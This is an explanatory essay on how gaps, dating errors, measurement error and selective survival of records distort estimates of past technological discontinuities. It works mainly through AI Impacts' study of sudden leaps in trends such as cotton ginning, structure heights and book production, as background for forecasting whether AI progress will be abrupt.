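# How far the quality of historical records limits what past technology trends can show

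## What it means to call a present trend unusual

People who forecast technology rely heavily on comparisons with the past. To judge whether a tenfold improvement in a machine over one year is unusual, they need to know how fast similar machines improved before. That information has to come from historical records, which are incomplete. Many measurements have not survived, scholars have filled some of the gaps with estimates, and small, loosely organised groups did much of the work that the records describe. Economic historians and researchers who study science have long had to ask how far these faults limit what we can learn from the past. The same question now matters in the debate over whether artificial intelligence will advance smoothly or in leaps.

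AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected historical cases of sudden leaps in technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains why it matters whether AI will advance in a leap. Advanced AI that arrives in a leap is more likely to come sooner than predicted and to shift power sharply. Researchers who expect a leap should study how to prepare for it more than when today's trends will reach human level. The frequency of leaps in other technologies gives a starting expectation for AI, which evidence about AI itself can raise or lower.

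### Metrics, baselines and reference classes

A metric is a quantity that someone tracks over time. Choosing one is hard because the same technology can be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists the cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton that users clean per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injuries. A new gin might greatly improve the laboratory figure but barely change the cost. The metric also includes how the researcher gets the information. AI Impacts gives the half-serious example of cotton ginned per day "as claimed in a source findable by us within one day of searching online".

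A baseline is the past rate of change against which a researcher compares a new observation. The period chosen for the baseline can determine whether a trend looks unusual. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, though, growth rates have risen a great deal. A researcher who uses only the period since 1900 would therefore see a sharp acceleration as a break from the past, while one who uses the full 10,000 years would see it as part of a long-run pattern to which the twentieth century was an exception.

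A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to learn from, and a base rate is how often something happened in that class. If 5 of 50 comparable trends contained a leap, the base rate is 10%. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the formal use of reference classes in forecasting to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that neglecting how similar cases turned out is perhaps the largest source of error in forecasts. The reliability of a base rate depends on how the class was chosen. AI Impacts found ten events that each clearly exceeded a century of earlier progress, but it had searched for trends likely to contain such events, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper limit.

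### Shapes of growth

A baseline also assumes a pattern of growth. Suppose a metric starts at 100 and gains 10 in its first year. Under linear growth, it gains 10 every year. Under exponential growth, it gains 10% every year, so the yearly gain gets larger. Under superexponential growth, the percentage also rises as the total grows. For example, it could be 10% when the total is 100 and 20% when the total is 200.

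| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 |
| Superexponential | 100 | 110 | 122 | 180 | 613 |

After two years the values in the three rows differ by about one unit, which is too little to detect in a record accurate to within 3%. By year ten the differences are obvious. A forecaster with a short or rough record therefore has to choose the shape of the trend partly by assumption, and extrapolations from different shapes soon diverge.

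The world economy is the standard example of superexponential growth. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* reports that, on average, the economy doubled faster as it grew. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years, but this is an inference, because no one recorded output at the time.

### A jump, a new pace, a new high

"Unusual" and "unprecedented" can refer to at least three different things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

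One kind of unusual change is a jump, a single step far beyond where the trend was heading. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at the old pace. To call something a jump, a researcher needs at least two earlier points to draw a trend through, and some confidence that there was no earlier, unrecorded bridge with an intermediate span.

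A trend's growth rate can also change with hardly any jump. Just after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years against a straight line through all the records, because the new records followed each other so closely that none got far ahead. Many current claims about AI are claims about a change in growth rate. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the group's capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Such a claim depends on a run of good measurements both before and after the supposed change, and Epoch AI warns that its index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so even a recent baseline can be unreliable.

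A trend can also be called unusual because it has reached a level never reached before. This is the weakest sense, since every new record in a rising metric qualifies. The tallest building in the world is unprecedented on the day it opens, even if it is only a metre taller than the last one. The claim depends only on the previous maximum, not on a rate, so one forgotten earlier case is enough to refute it, whereas a rate calculated from fifty points will usually change little if another point is found.

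### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" for a jump ahead of the baseline, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. That puts bridges and explosives on one scale. For a linear trend the sum is

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed.

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

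Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, it shows how far ahead of schedule an advance arrived, and a sudden jump that only makes up for long stagnation does not count. If the metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800, the gain would still be worth 100 years, but 100 years would have passed, so the discontinuity would be zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also labels some discontinuities robust, meaning that a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from a well-established trend. This label matters because the formula can produce a number from almost any data. When the earlier points are few or scattered, many different lines fit them, so it is not surprising if a new point misses one of them. For changes of pace, AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to keep expecting the old rate after one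 jump and to start a new trend after two in a row.

The size of the discontinuity is calculated by dividing by the past rate of progress, so it is sensitive to that rate. If the metric had really been rising by four units a year, the same invention would be 45 years ahead. At one unit a year, it would be 195 years ahead. The shape of the past trend also matters. Growth of a third of 1% a year adds the same two units when the metric is at 600, but it compounds. The metric would then reach 800 in about 86 years, which cuts the discontinuity to 81 years. The difference is small because the growth is slow. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, AI Impacts gets a discontinuity of around 400 years if ship size was growing exponentially, and 11 or 13 years if it was growing superexponentially, as the size of the largest warships of the period seems to have done.

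It also matters whose expectations the baseline represents. Korzekwa distinguishes what happened from what a forecaster at the time would have predicted. Steamships had been cutting the time of an Atlantic crossing for decades before the first non-stop flight in 1919, and people then could not have told whether the improvement was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, which puts the flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster in 1919 might reasonably have assumed exponential improvement, and the flight would have beaten that forecast by far less. Today's researchers can also pool records from several countries that probably no single person could consult then. AI Impacts mostly describes what happened, partly to avoid inventing a hypothetical forecaster, so its figures measure surprise only indirectly.

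### A defective record and an incomparable past

Suppose the records of some eighteenth-century craft show progress in great leaps. Should that make anybody expect leaps today?

The leaps in the historical record may never have happened. AI Impacts' figures for cotton ginning contain two apparent jumps before Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, one in 1747 and one in 1788, each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts thinks its own ignorance of early gins could easily explain both. If people built a series of slightly better machines and nobody recorded them, gradual progress will look like a sudden jump. A record can be defective in other ways too. Chroniclers may have noted the spectacular machines and passed over the ordinary ones, or a later scholar may have supplied a figure that nobody ever measured. Record-keeping may also have improved over time, so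 that some of the apparent growth comes from more complete records.

Alternatively, the record may be accurate but describe a past that isn't comparable to the present. The leaps may have happened exactly as recorded, in a craft that a handful of people practiced in their spare time, which worked differently from an industry with thousands of salaried engineers. In the debate over AI, the two main versions of this objection are that lower investment made earlier progress more uneven and that earlier thinking about technology was too careless to learn from.

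Incomplete records are a separate problem from a past that isn't comparable to the present. If somebody found complete ledgers for every gin workshop of the eighteenth century, we could tell whether the thousand-year jumps were real or were a series of small steps, but the ledgers wouldn't change how few people were working on gins. Better archives can fix a defective record. They can at most document how the processes that produced the old cases differed from the one that produced the new case. Whether that difference matters depends on an argument about causes, here whether a small research effort makes progress jumpier, and by how much.

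Forecasters of large building projects meet both problems, even though past projects have budgets and final accounts. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of forecasting from precedent. It also concedes that such forecasts may miss outcomes that have no precedent, though it says this should be rare. That seems fair for a bridge or a railway, but less obviously so for a technology that, if its advocates are right, is important because it has no close precedent.

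The two problems also make each other harder to solve. A forecaster worried about comparability can keep only the well-funded fields of recent decades, which also tend to have better records, but this leaves so few cases that one more could shift the base rate. Going back further adds cases, but they have worse data and resemble the present less. And since small efforts tend to leave few records, a jagged line in an old record can reflect poor documentation, real unevenness, or both, and a forecaster can't tell which from the line alone.

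### Classical and non-classical error

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true one. Statisticians call it classical when it averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. For example, a surveyor with a shaky instrument makes classical errors if the readings are too high as often as too low, for tall and short towers alike.

The effect of these errors depends on whether they are in the metric or the date. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (Thurow, 2025) sets out the standard result for fitting a line. Classical error in the outcome, here the metric, adds scatter but doesn't change the slope on average, while classical error in the explanatory variable, here the date, flattens the line. Misdated inventions therefore make past progress look slower than it was. If the true dates have a standard deviation of 30 years and the dating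 errors have one of 10, the fitted slope is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9, times the true slope. A true rate of two units a year then appears as 1.8, and the 95-year discontinuity above appears as 106 years. Collecting more inventions with equally bad dates would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

Measurement error affects rates more than levels, because a rate depends on the difference between two readings and both contain errors. Suppose a metric truly rose from 590 to 600 in five years and each reading is typically off by 10, or less than 2%. The typical error in the difference is about 14, which is more than the whole change. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a similar problem in political science, where researchers often subtract each country's average and study only the remaining movement. If 90% of the variation in a recorded variable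 is real, and lasting differences between countries make up 75% of the total variation, then only (0.90 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 60%, of the remaining movement is real. Rosenberg estimates that about half the signal is lost this way for income per head and for Polity scores, which rate how democratic countries are. A series can therefore show reliably that one country is richer than another and still be a poor guide to how fast either was growing.

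Calculating the size of a discontinuity means dividing a gain by the past rate, so errors in that rate exaggerate discontinuities on average, even when the errors themselves average out to zero. Suppose the true rate is two units a year, but a poor record makes it look like one or three with equal chance. A 200-unit gain made in five years then counts as a discontinuity of either 195 or 62 years. The average of those is 128 years, but the true figure is 95.

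Error is non-classical when it is biased in one direction or correlated with the true value. Thurow compared what Germans told a survey about their earnings with what their employers had reported to the social security authorities. On average people understated their pay, and their errors were correlated with their true income and from one year to the next. Such errors can make a trend look flatter or steeper than it was. Thurow shows that they can even make a rise look like a fall if they are large and strongly enough negatively correlated with the true values. Historical records are prone to this kind of error. An inventor with a machine to sell has a motive to overstate what it can do, and if only the early figures come from such people, the growth that followed will look too slow and the present trend too steep by comparison. If instead the early record missed much of what people produced,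 past growth will look too fast, and a real acceleration today may look like a continuation of the past trend.

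## How gaps and widely spaced dates distort past rates of progress

Gaps between records can distort a trend even if every surviving figure is exact. A historian may know what one machine could do in 1750 and what another could do in 1793, but nothing about the 43 years between. Drawing a trend through those two dates requires an assumption about the missing years, which can create the appearance of a leap that never happened or hide one that did. AI Impacts repeatedly met this problem when it counted leaps in past technology, and its results depend considerably on how it handled the gaps.

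### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts examined 38 trends (37 in one of its summaries) in about 21 areas of technology. They include the height of the tallest structure, the energy of particle accelerators and American deaths from syphilis. The researchers deliberately picked trends likely to contain leaps and gathered dated figures for each from existing datasets and secondary sources. They counted every figure that was at least ten years ahead of the earlier rate of progress.

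| | Discontinuities | Trends with at least one | Events behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ten years or more) | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| A century or more | 39 | 15 | 29 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Robust, and a century or more | 14 | 12 | 10 |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can raise several metrics. The Eiffel Tower, for instance, counts in three trends for the height of structures. Most of the discontinuities are not robust, and 48 of the 63 events produced no robust ones.

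The earliest of the ten events in the bottom row is the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, from about 2650 BC. The other nine date from between 1858 and 1987. They are the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a far higher temperature than any before it.

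The estimated frequency of large discontinuities depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point, and on which years are included. AI Impacts found an average of one robust discontinuity of a century or more per thousand years of each trend. When it pooled the years of all the metrics, the rate of discontinuities was only about 0.02% a year, but it warns that this figure depends heavily on how many thousands of poorly recorded early years are included. The altitude series alone covers some 350,000 years, nearly all of them without data. Counting per data point avoids that dilution, and 1.4% of new data points were robust discontinuities of a century or more.

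AI Impacts also says that its data and analysis probably contain many minor errors. It infers this from how often it has found and corrected mistakes, and from how unreliable its sources are. It still expects the broad outlines to hold.

### Rules for thin data

AI Impacts does not treat a point as a possible discontinuity if fewer than two earlier points exist, if its researchers suspect that earlier figures are missing, or if the value is too ambiguous. Such points can still help set the baseline for later ones. These rules exclude two early cotton gins that seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, so neither is among the 88 discontinuities.

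When a date or value is uncertain, AI Impacts records the cautious end of the range. A metric somewhere between 10 and 12 is recorded as 10, and an advance made between 2010 and 2015 is dated to 2015. A late date makes that advance look less sudden, because more years have passed since the previous record, but it makes the next advance look more sudden. Suppose a metric stood at 100 in 1900, reached 110 at an unknown date between 1940 and 1960, and reached 150 in 1970. If the middle figure is dated to 1960, the earlier rate is a sixth of a unit a year and the last step is 230 years ahead of the earlier trend. If it is dated to 1940, the earlier rate is a quarter of a unit a year and the last step is only 130 years ahead. Low values have a similar effect, and AI Impacts says it may note a likely higher value where it would matter to the following point.

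The researchers calculate the rate by choosing a period and taking the average progress between its first and last points, rather than fitting a line through all the points. An error in either end point therefore directly changes the rate, while the points in between affect it only by influencing which period the researchers choose.

The project's last safeguard is to judge whether a discontinuity is robust, and the Eiffel Tower shows why this is needed. The tallest structure ever built was about 5 metres high in 10,000 BC and 169 metres high in 1884, when the Washington Monument held the record, an average gain of about 1.4 centimetres a year. The Eiffel Tower added another 131 metres in 1889, which put it about 9,450 years ahead of that trend. The researchers did not count this as robust, because the record had hardly moved for thousands of years and so offered little continuing progress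 to depart from. They also tracked the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time, a record that can fall when a building collapses or burns. That record rose from 147 to 169 metres between 1874 and 1884, and the tower was 54 years ahead of this faster trend. The researchers counted this as robust, though with some doubt because the recent trend had only four points.

Checking whether a discontinuity is robust can remove a false jump from a series with few records, but it can't restore a real jump that fell into a gap. Counts of robust discontinuities will therefore tend to be low for badly recorded periods, whatever happened in them. The check also isn't always strict. The Pyramid of Djoser passed it even though the series contains only two earlier heights, 5 metres and 13 metres, which are 6,000 years apart.

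### How a missing record creates a jump

Suppose historians know of three machines for the same task. One did 10 units of work a day in 1700, one did 12 in 1750, and a famous one did 60 in 1793. Between 1700 and 1750, daily output rose by 0.04 units a year. At that rate, the next 48 units would have taken 1,200 years, but they took 43. The famous machine is therefore 1,157 years ahead of the trend.

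Then somebody finds a forgotten machine from 1785 that did 50 units a day. The average gain from 1700 to 1785 is now 0.47 units a year, and at that rate the last 10 units would take about 21 years. They took eight, so the famous machine is only 13 years ahead of the trend. But the series still has a huge jump, now at the forgotten machine, which is 915 years ahead of the trend before it. More machines would have to be found to break up that jump. The table uses the average rate since 1700 throughout.

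| Figures that survive | Lead of the 1793 machine | Largest lead in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1700, 12 in 1750, 60 in 1793 | 1,157 years | 1,157 years (1793) |
| The same, with 50 in 1785 | 13 years | 915 years (1785) |
| The same, with 20 in 1760, 30 in 1770 and 40 in 1778 | 13 years | 190 years (1760) |

Better records can increase the number of discontinuities while making them smaller. In the bottom row, all five machines after 1750 are more than ten years ahead, by 190, 50, 27, 19 and 13 years. If the researcher counts the first two and then starts a new trend from 1750, as the AI Impacts rule of thumb suggests, the last three are ahead by about three years or less. The series then shows gradual progress before and after a change of pace. A gap in the records can make this change look like a leap, but the change itself is as reliable as the figures at its ends. No newly found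 record from between 1750 and 1793 could remove it, because the metric gained 2 units in the fifty years before 1750 and 48 in the 43 years after.

The real history of the cotton gin follows the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) relies mostly on second-hand or third-hand claims from the 1700s. It dates each figure by when somebody made the claim, because the researchers could seldom find when the machine was built. There are few credible records from that century. A foot-powered gin cleaned about 33 pounds per worker per day in 1747. Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin of 1788, which ran on animal, wind or water power, cleaned 125, and an improved version of Whitney's gin cleaned 333 in 1795.

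That last machine, the most famous gin in history, comes out 23 years ahead of the trend. The trend is the growth of about 3.3% a year between the 1747 and 1788 gins, and the researchers distrust the apparent jumps at both of those machines. They estimate that productivity grew by about 0.05% a year before 1747. At that rate, the step from 125 to 333 pounds would be more than 1,900 years ahead. The 23-year figure therefore depends on two obscure gins and on the decision to start a new baseline with them.

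There is no credible measurement of Whitney's original gin of 1793. AI Impacts puts it at most 25 years ahead of the previous trend, if it was as good as the improved version, and 13 years ahead if it accounted for half the progress since Eve's gin. Whitney himself estimated 1,250 pounds per worker per day, but AI Impacts did not use this figure because later machines of the same type did not reach 400. Using it would have put the gin about 65 years ahead.

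The researchers relied heavily on a book by the historian Angela Lakwete, who describes a series of steps between the hand-cranked roller and Eve's machine. One gin freed the worker's hands, another replaced human power with animals or water, and Eve's then fed itself. These steps make it more plausible that small unrecorded improvements lie behind the apparent jumps. Lakwete also calls Whitney's gin unprecedented, because it pulled the fibre off with wire teeth where every earlier gin had pinched it off with rollers. She still argues that the history of cotton in America was one of continuity. The two claims are compatible because a machine can work on a new principle without changing the course of its industry.

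Other data series support Lakwete on that point. AI Impacts found that American cotton production was already growing fast in the few years of data before 1793 and continued at a similar pace afterwards, and that some planters kept their foot gins until the mid-1860s. This evidence is indirect, since something other than ginning may have limited output, but it suggests that the record is not missing a large, sudden improvement in the overall cost of cleaning cotton in the 1790s. No similar evidence is available for the gins of 1747 and 1788, whose jumps remain unexplained.

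### How a gap hides a jump

Gaps can also make progress look smoother than it was. Suppose a metric stood at 100 in 1600, doubled by 1610 and then stayed at 200 until 1700. If only the figures for 1600 and 1700 survive, the progress will look like a steady gain of one unit a year.

How well a gap in the records hides a leap in progress depends on what happened after the leap. The discontinuity formula subtracts elapsed time, so a leap worth fifty years of progress disappears from the calculation if progress then stops for fifty years before the next surviving date. If progress instead resumes its old pace at once, the extra fifty years of progress will still show up at the next date, but a researcher can't tell when in the gap it happened or whether it came in one step.

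The heights of the tallest structures show how large a leap a gap in the records could hide. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a hundred years of pyramid building. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral reached 160 metres in 1311. If the only surviving heights were the 13 metres of about 4000 BC and the 160 metres of 1311, we would infer that builders had been adding just under 3 centimetres a year. We know about the leap because the pyramids are still standing, but few inventions are as durable, so similar leaps in other technologies could be missing from the records.

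Book production is harder to assess because the figures were never annual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) uses estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in the preceding hundred years, with one estimate per century until 1500 and one every fifty years after that. Five of the roughly sixteen estimates qualify as discontinuities: 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press around 1439, so only the last two could reflect it.

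With dates this far apart, a ten-year threshold means very little. If a century passes between figures, production has to grow only a tenth faster than before to come out ten years ahead. The 180-year departure in 1500 is larger, but even that need not involve a sudden event. The estimates are 2.75 million books for the fourteenth century, which implies that the continent was making perhaps 38,000 a year by 1400, and 17.6 million for the fifteenth. Steady growth of about 2.6% a year from 1400 onwards would produce the fifteenth-century total. Flat output until 1454, an overnight ninefold leap, and flat output for the rest of the century would produce the same total, so the series can't distinguish between the two histories.

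AI Impacts says the five discontinuities are weak evidence about whether annual production ever jumped, and it judged none of them robust. The series is better evidence that growth sped up. Production's doubling time fell from 104 years before 1500 to 43 years afterwards, though the manuscript estimates behind the earlier figure are shaky.

Gaps in the price record also make it hard to judge how abruptly the printing press cut the cost of copying books. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins for each section of a translation of Plato and produced 1,025 copies, whereas a scribe might have charged one florin for a single copy of a section. On those figures, the cost per copy fell about 341-fold. But for England before 1450 there are only 32 price quotations, for manuscripts of varying size and quality. They include a steep fall around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing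 parchment. AI Impacts concludes that printing was clearly a discontinuity if the baseline starts after that fall, but not clearly one if the baseline includes it.

### Why progress looks faster over short spans

Wide spacing also affects measured rates in a way that has nothing to do with missing inventions. Imagine a metric that changes at random each year, with no trend. In a typical year it moves up or down by 10%. Over several years many of the ups and downs cancel, so the total change grows more slowly than the time. For independent yearly changes it grows with the square root of the number of years:

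typical total change after *n* years = 10% × √*n*

typical change per year = 10% × √*n* ÷ *n* = 10% ÷ √*n*

The typical rate of change is 10% a year when measured over one year, 5% over 4 years, 2% over 25 years and 1% over 100 years. Strictly speaking, this pattern applies to changes in the logarithm of the metric. The underlying process is the same in each case, but a researcher who has yearly figures for the present and one figure per century for the past will find progress ten times as fast in the present.

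The discontinuity formula mixes long and short spans in this way. If the baseline comes from a century-long interval, it will typically be about 1% a year. An ordinary year with a 10% rise then counts as ten years of progress, which puts it nine years ahead of schedule. A year with a 20% rise, which is not very rare, is nineteen years ahead and would be counted as a moderate discontinuity, although it is only noise. In a well-recorded series, a researcher would see that the metric often moves that much and would not call the jump robust, but a series with one figure per century has too few data points to show this.

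Geologists call this pattern the Sadler effect. They can calculate how fast sediment builds up by dividing a deposit's thickness by the time it took to form, as *Sediment accumulation rates and bias* (2007), a post on the geology blog Clastic Detritus, explains. Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 such rates in *Sediment accumulation rates and the completeness of stratigraphic sections* (1981) and found that the average rate fell as the time span grew. This was mainly because sediment builds up unevenly, though measurement error and the compaction of old sediment contributed. A river may leave several centimetres of mud in one flood and then nothing for years. A rate measured over a few days of flooding is therefore very high, while one measured over ten thousand years is lower because it includes the periods when nothing arrived or erosion removed earlier sediment.

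Sadler estimated how complete a sediment record is by comparing the long-term rate of accumulation with the short-term one. If sediment accumulates at 1 millimetre a year over centuries but only 0.1 millimetres a year over a million years, probably about a tenth of the centuries left any sediment. McShea and Raup (1986) objected that the published rates are too biased a sample to support such estimates. Geologists may, for example, prefer to measure where a lot of sediment is arriving. Even if this objection is right, uneven deposition still affects measured rates.

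The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported in 1983 that evolution, too, seems faster over shorter intervals. According to *Three modes of evolution* (2024), the effect in the fossil series he studied is even stronger than the square-root rule predicts. Animals' shape and size change about as much over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, so the measured rate falls tenfold whenever the interval grows tenfold. The rates begin to follow the square-root rule only over still longer periods.

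The closest test for technology is *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012), which compares 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of houses. A typical dimension changes by 2.2% over one year and by about 42% over a thousand years, which is some 63 times slower per year. Archaeologists tend to measure older periods over longer intervals, and Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of why the pace of change seems to rise towards the present. But these dimensions could shrink as well as grow, and few of them measure how well anything worked. Perreault leaves open whether the finding extends to the performance of modern information technology.

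Researchers usually express the effect as an exponent, the power of the time span with which the measured rate changes.

| Exponent | Effect of a tenfold longer span on the measured rate | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Perfectly steady progress |
| −0.5 | About 3 times slower | Independent random changes |
| −0.6 | About 4 times slower | Artefacts, in Perreault's data |
| −1 | 10 times slower | Change unrelated to the length of time |

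Researchers disagree about what the steeper exponents mean. A rate is change divided by time, so plotting rates against time means plotting a ratio against its own denominator, which almost guarantees a downward slope. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six biological datasets and found that differences in time span alone accounted for more than 99% of the pattern. They recommend looking at how the amount of change grows with time. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, trace the pattern to errors that do not depend on the length of the interval. If errors in two readings typically add up to 14 units, they add 14 units a year to a rate measured over one year and 0.14 units a year to one measured over a century.

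Whether the high short-term rates come from real fluctuations, errors or simple arithmetic, comparing past with present requires adjusting for the time span each rate covers. Without that adjustment, a rate over one year is not comparable with a rate over a century.

Climate research shows how much allowing for time span can change a conclusion. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the ocean surface warmed by around 10°C in some 60,000 years, about 42 times slower than the warming of the past half-century. But Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record*, compiled 194 temperature changes and found that the measured rate falls about eightfold for every tenfold increase in time span. Because a rate is an amount divided by time, it can seem to depend on time span even when the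 amount does not, so they also tested the amount of warming or cooling against time span. When they shuffled the amounts at random, rates still seemed to depend on time span in all 10,000 trials, while amounts did so in only about 5%, as expected by chance. The real amounts did grow with time span, though slowly. Kemp and colleagues infer that the ancient warming probably exceeded today's pace for at least some decades, and they urge caution in calling recent rates unprecedented on geological evidence.

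Many technology metrics are records, such as the tallest structure ever built, and a record can't go down. These metrics therefore lack the reversals that cause the square-root rule, but long pauses are enough to produce a similar effect. *Real and Apparent Changes in Sediment Deposition Rates Through Time* (2009) shows mathematically that measured rates keep falling as the time span grows if very long pauses are common enough. If pauses have a maximum length, the average rate eventually settles at a constant value. The 573 years between Lincoln Cathedral's height record and the Washington Monument's suggest that pauses in technology can be very long.

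The effect is weaker where progress is fast and regular. If a metric grows by 2% a year on average, with the same random 10% yearly changes on top, the typical measured rate is about 10% over one year, 2.8% over 25 years and 2.2% over a hundred. After the first few decades the trend outweighs the noise, and a longer span makes little further difference. The bias therefore matters most to forecasters when the yearly changes are large compared with the trend. Wilner (2024), writing about erosion by glaciers, notes that the bias can either imitate or mask a true change in rate. A real acceleration may not show at all if the old figures come from short bursts of activity and the new ones from long averages.

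### Why most of the discontinuities fall after 1800

About three-quarters of the 88 discontinuities date from after 1800, as do nine of the ten events that produced robust jumps of a century or more. The project's researchers offer two explanations. One is that far more data exist for recent centuries, and they don't count a jump when the data are too poor. The other is that technological progress really sped up.

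According to *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (2002), better records of the recent past may create the illusion that innovations have become more frequent, and a growing population would produce more of them even if each person were no more inventive than before.

The spacing of the dates also contributes. After 1800, new figures often arrive every few years, but the baseline can still reach back centuries. The Singer Building in New York, finished in 1908, was only 19 metres taller than the previous tallest building, yet it counts as 383 years ahead of the trend because that trend starts in 1221. The researchers did not judge this jump robust. Jumps like this one inflate the modern total without showing that large jumps are unusually common in the modern world.

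The number of jumps did not obviously keep rising through the twentieth century, as one might expect if either better data or faster progress were the whole explanation. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced robust discontinuities of any size, seven had happened by 1960. With only nine events, this is weak evidence. If each were equally likely to fall in either half of the period from 1900 to 2020, at least seven would fall in the first half about one time in eleven.

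## Which technologies get into the historical record

Most technologies have no series of dated measurements. For a technology to be among the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study, somebody had to measure it at the time, the figures had to survive, and a researcher had to choose it. The study will overstate how common sudden leaps were if technologies with leaps were more likely than others to meet these conditions, and understate it if they were less likely.

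### What people recorded and what survived

Sixteen of the trends that AI Impacts studied track what it calls product features, meaning qualities that are good to have but far from a product's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends contain 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends average 0.7. Figures for product features are probably also the easiest to find, because the owner of the world's tallest building has good reason to announce its height, and enthusiasts keep lists of past record holders. Fewer people recorded what a technology cost and achieved overall. If the best-documented metrics are also the most prone to discontinuities, a historian who relies on the available figures will overestimate how often discontinuities occur in technology.

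Even when people kept records, some later disappeared. The economic historian Petra Moser, in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (2007), starts a count of Connecticut patents in 1836 because a fire at the United States Patent Office destroyed all earlier records. Records of ships are missing from much earlier periods, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere explains in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The *Thalamegos*, an Egyptian vessel of about 200 BC, was 115 metres long, and Sempere found nothing longer in Europe until the 211-metre *Great Eastern* of 1858. Chinese and Javanese shipbuilders may have built longer ships in the meantime, but few records of their work survive. Sempere's main series therefore covers only European ships from the nineteenth century on. It can show how far the *Great Eastern* exceeded its immediate rivals in length, but not whether shipbuilders elsewhere had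 made similar leaps before.

### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, and a bounty for good examples. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. They then chose areas and metrics by how likely a jump seemed and how easily they could collect clear data. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, and the researchers left many out because they found no relevant figures. They also avoided metrics that were almost certain to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly delivery of seltzer to one researcher's street.

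Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large robust discontinuity, which is 32%. AI Impacts says this could at best inform an upper bound on the share for an arbitrary trend, because it went looking for trends with jumps. How far the true share lies below 32% depends on how much likelier a trend with such a jump was to be chosen than a trend without one. If that selection ratio is known, the correction is simple:

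true odds = observed odds ÷ selection ratio

The observed odds of a jump are 12 to 26, or 0.46. If trends with a jump were four times as likely to be chosen as trends without one, the true odds would be 0.115, which means about 10% of trends would have a jump.

| Selection ratio | True share of trends with a large robust discontinuity |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 32% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
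| 8 | 5% |

Nobody has measured the ratio, but it may not be very high. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the AI Impacts project, Katja Grace (2020) reports that suggested jumps often turned out not to be jumps. Penicillin, for example, produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The team also found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking, and Grace concludes that the deliberate search for them wasn't very effective. If the researchers were poor at guessing where jumps would be, their guesses can't have inflated the share much, though their preference for well-documented metrics still could have.

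The 32% isn't a strict upper limit either, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in them. The figure also depends on whether cases are counted by trend or by area of technology. The 12 trends belong to nine of the 21 areas, so the share by area is 43%. A forecaster has to decide whether the technology in question is more like a single trend, such as the height of the tallest building, or a whole area, such as tall structures.

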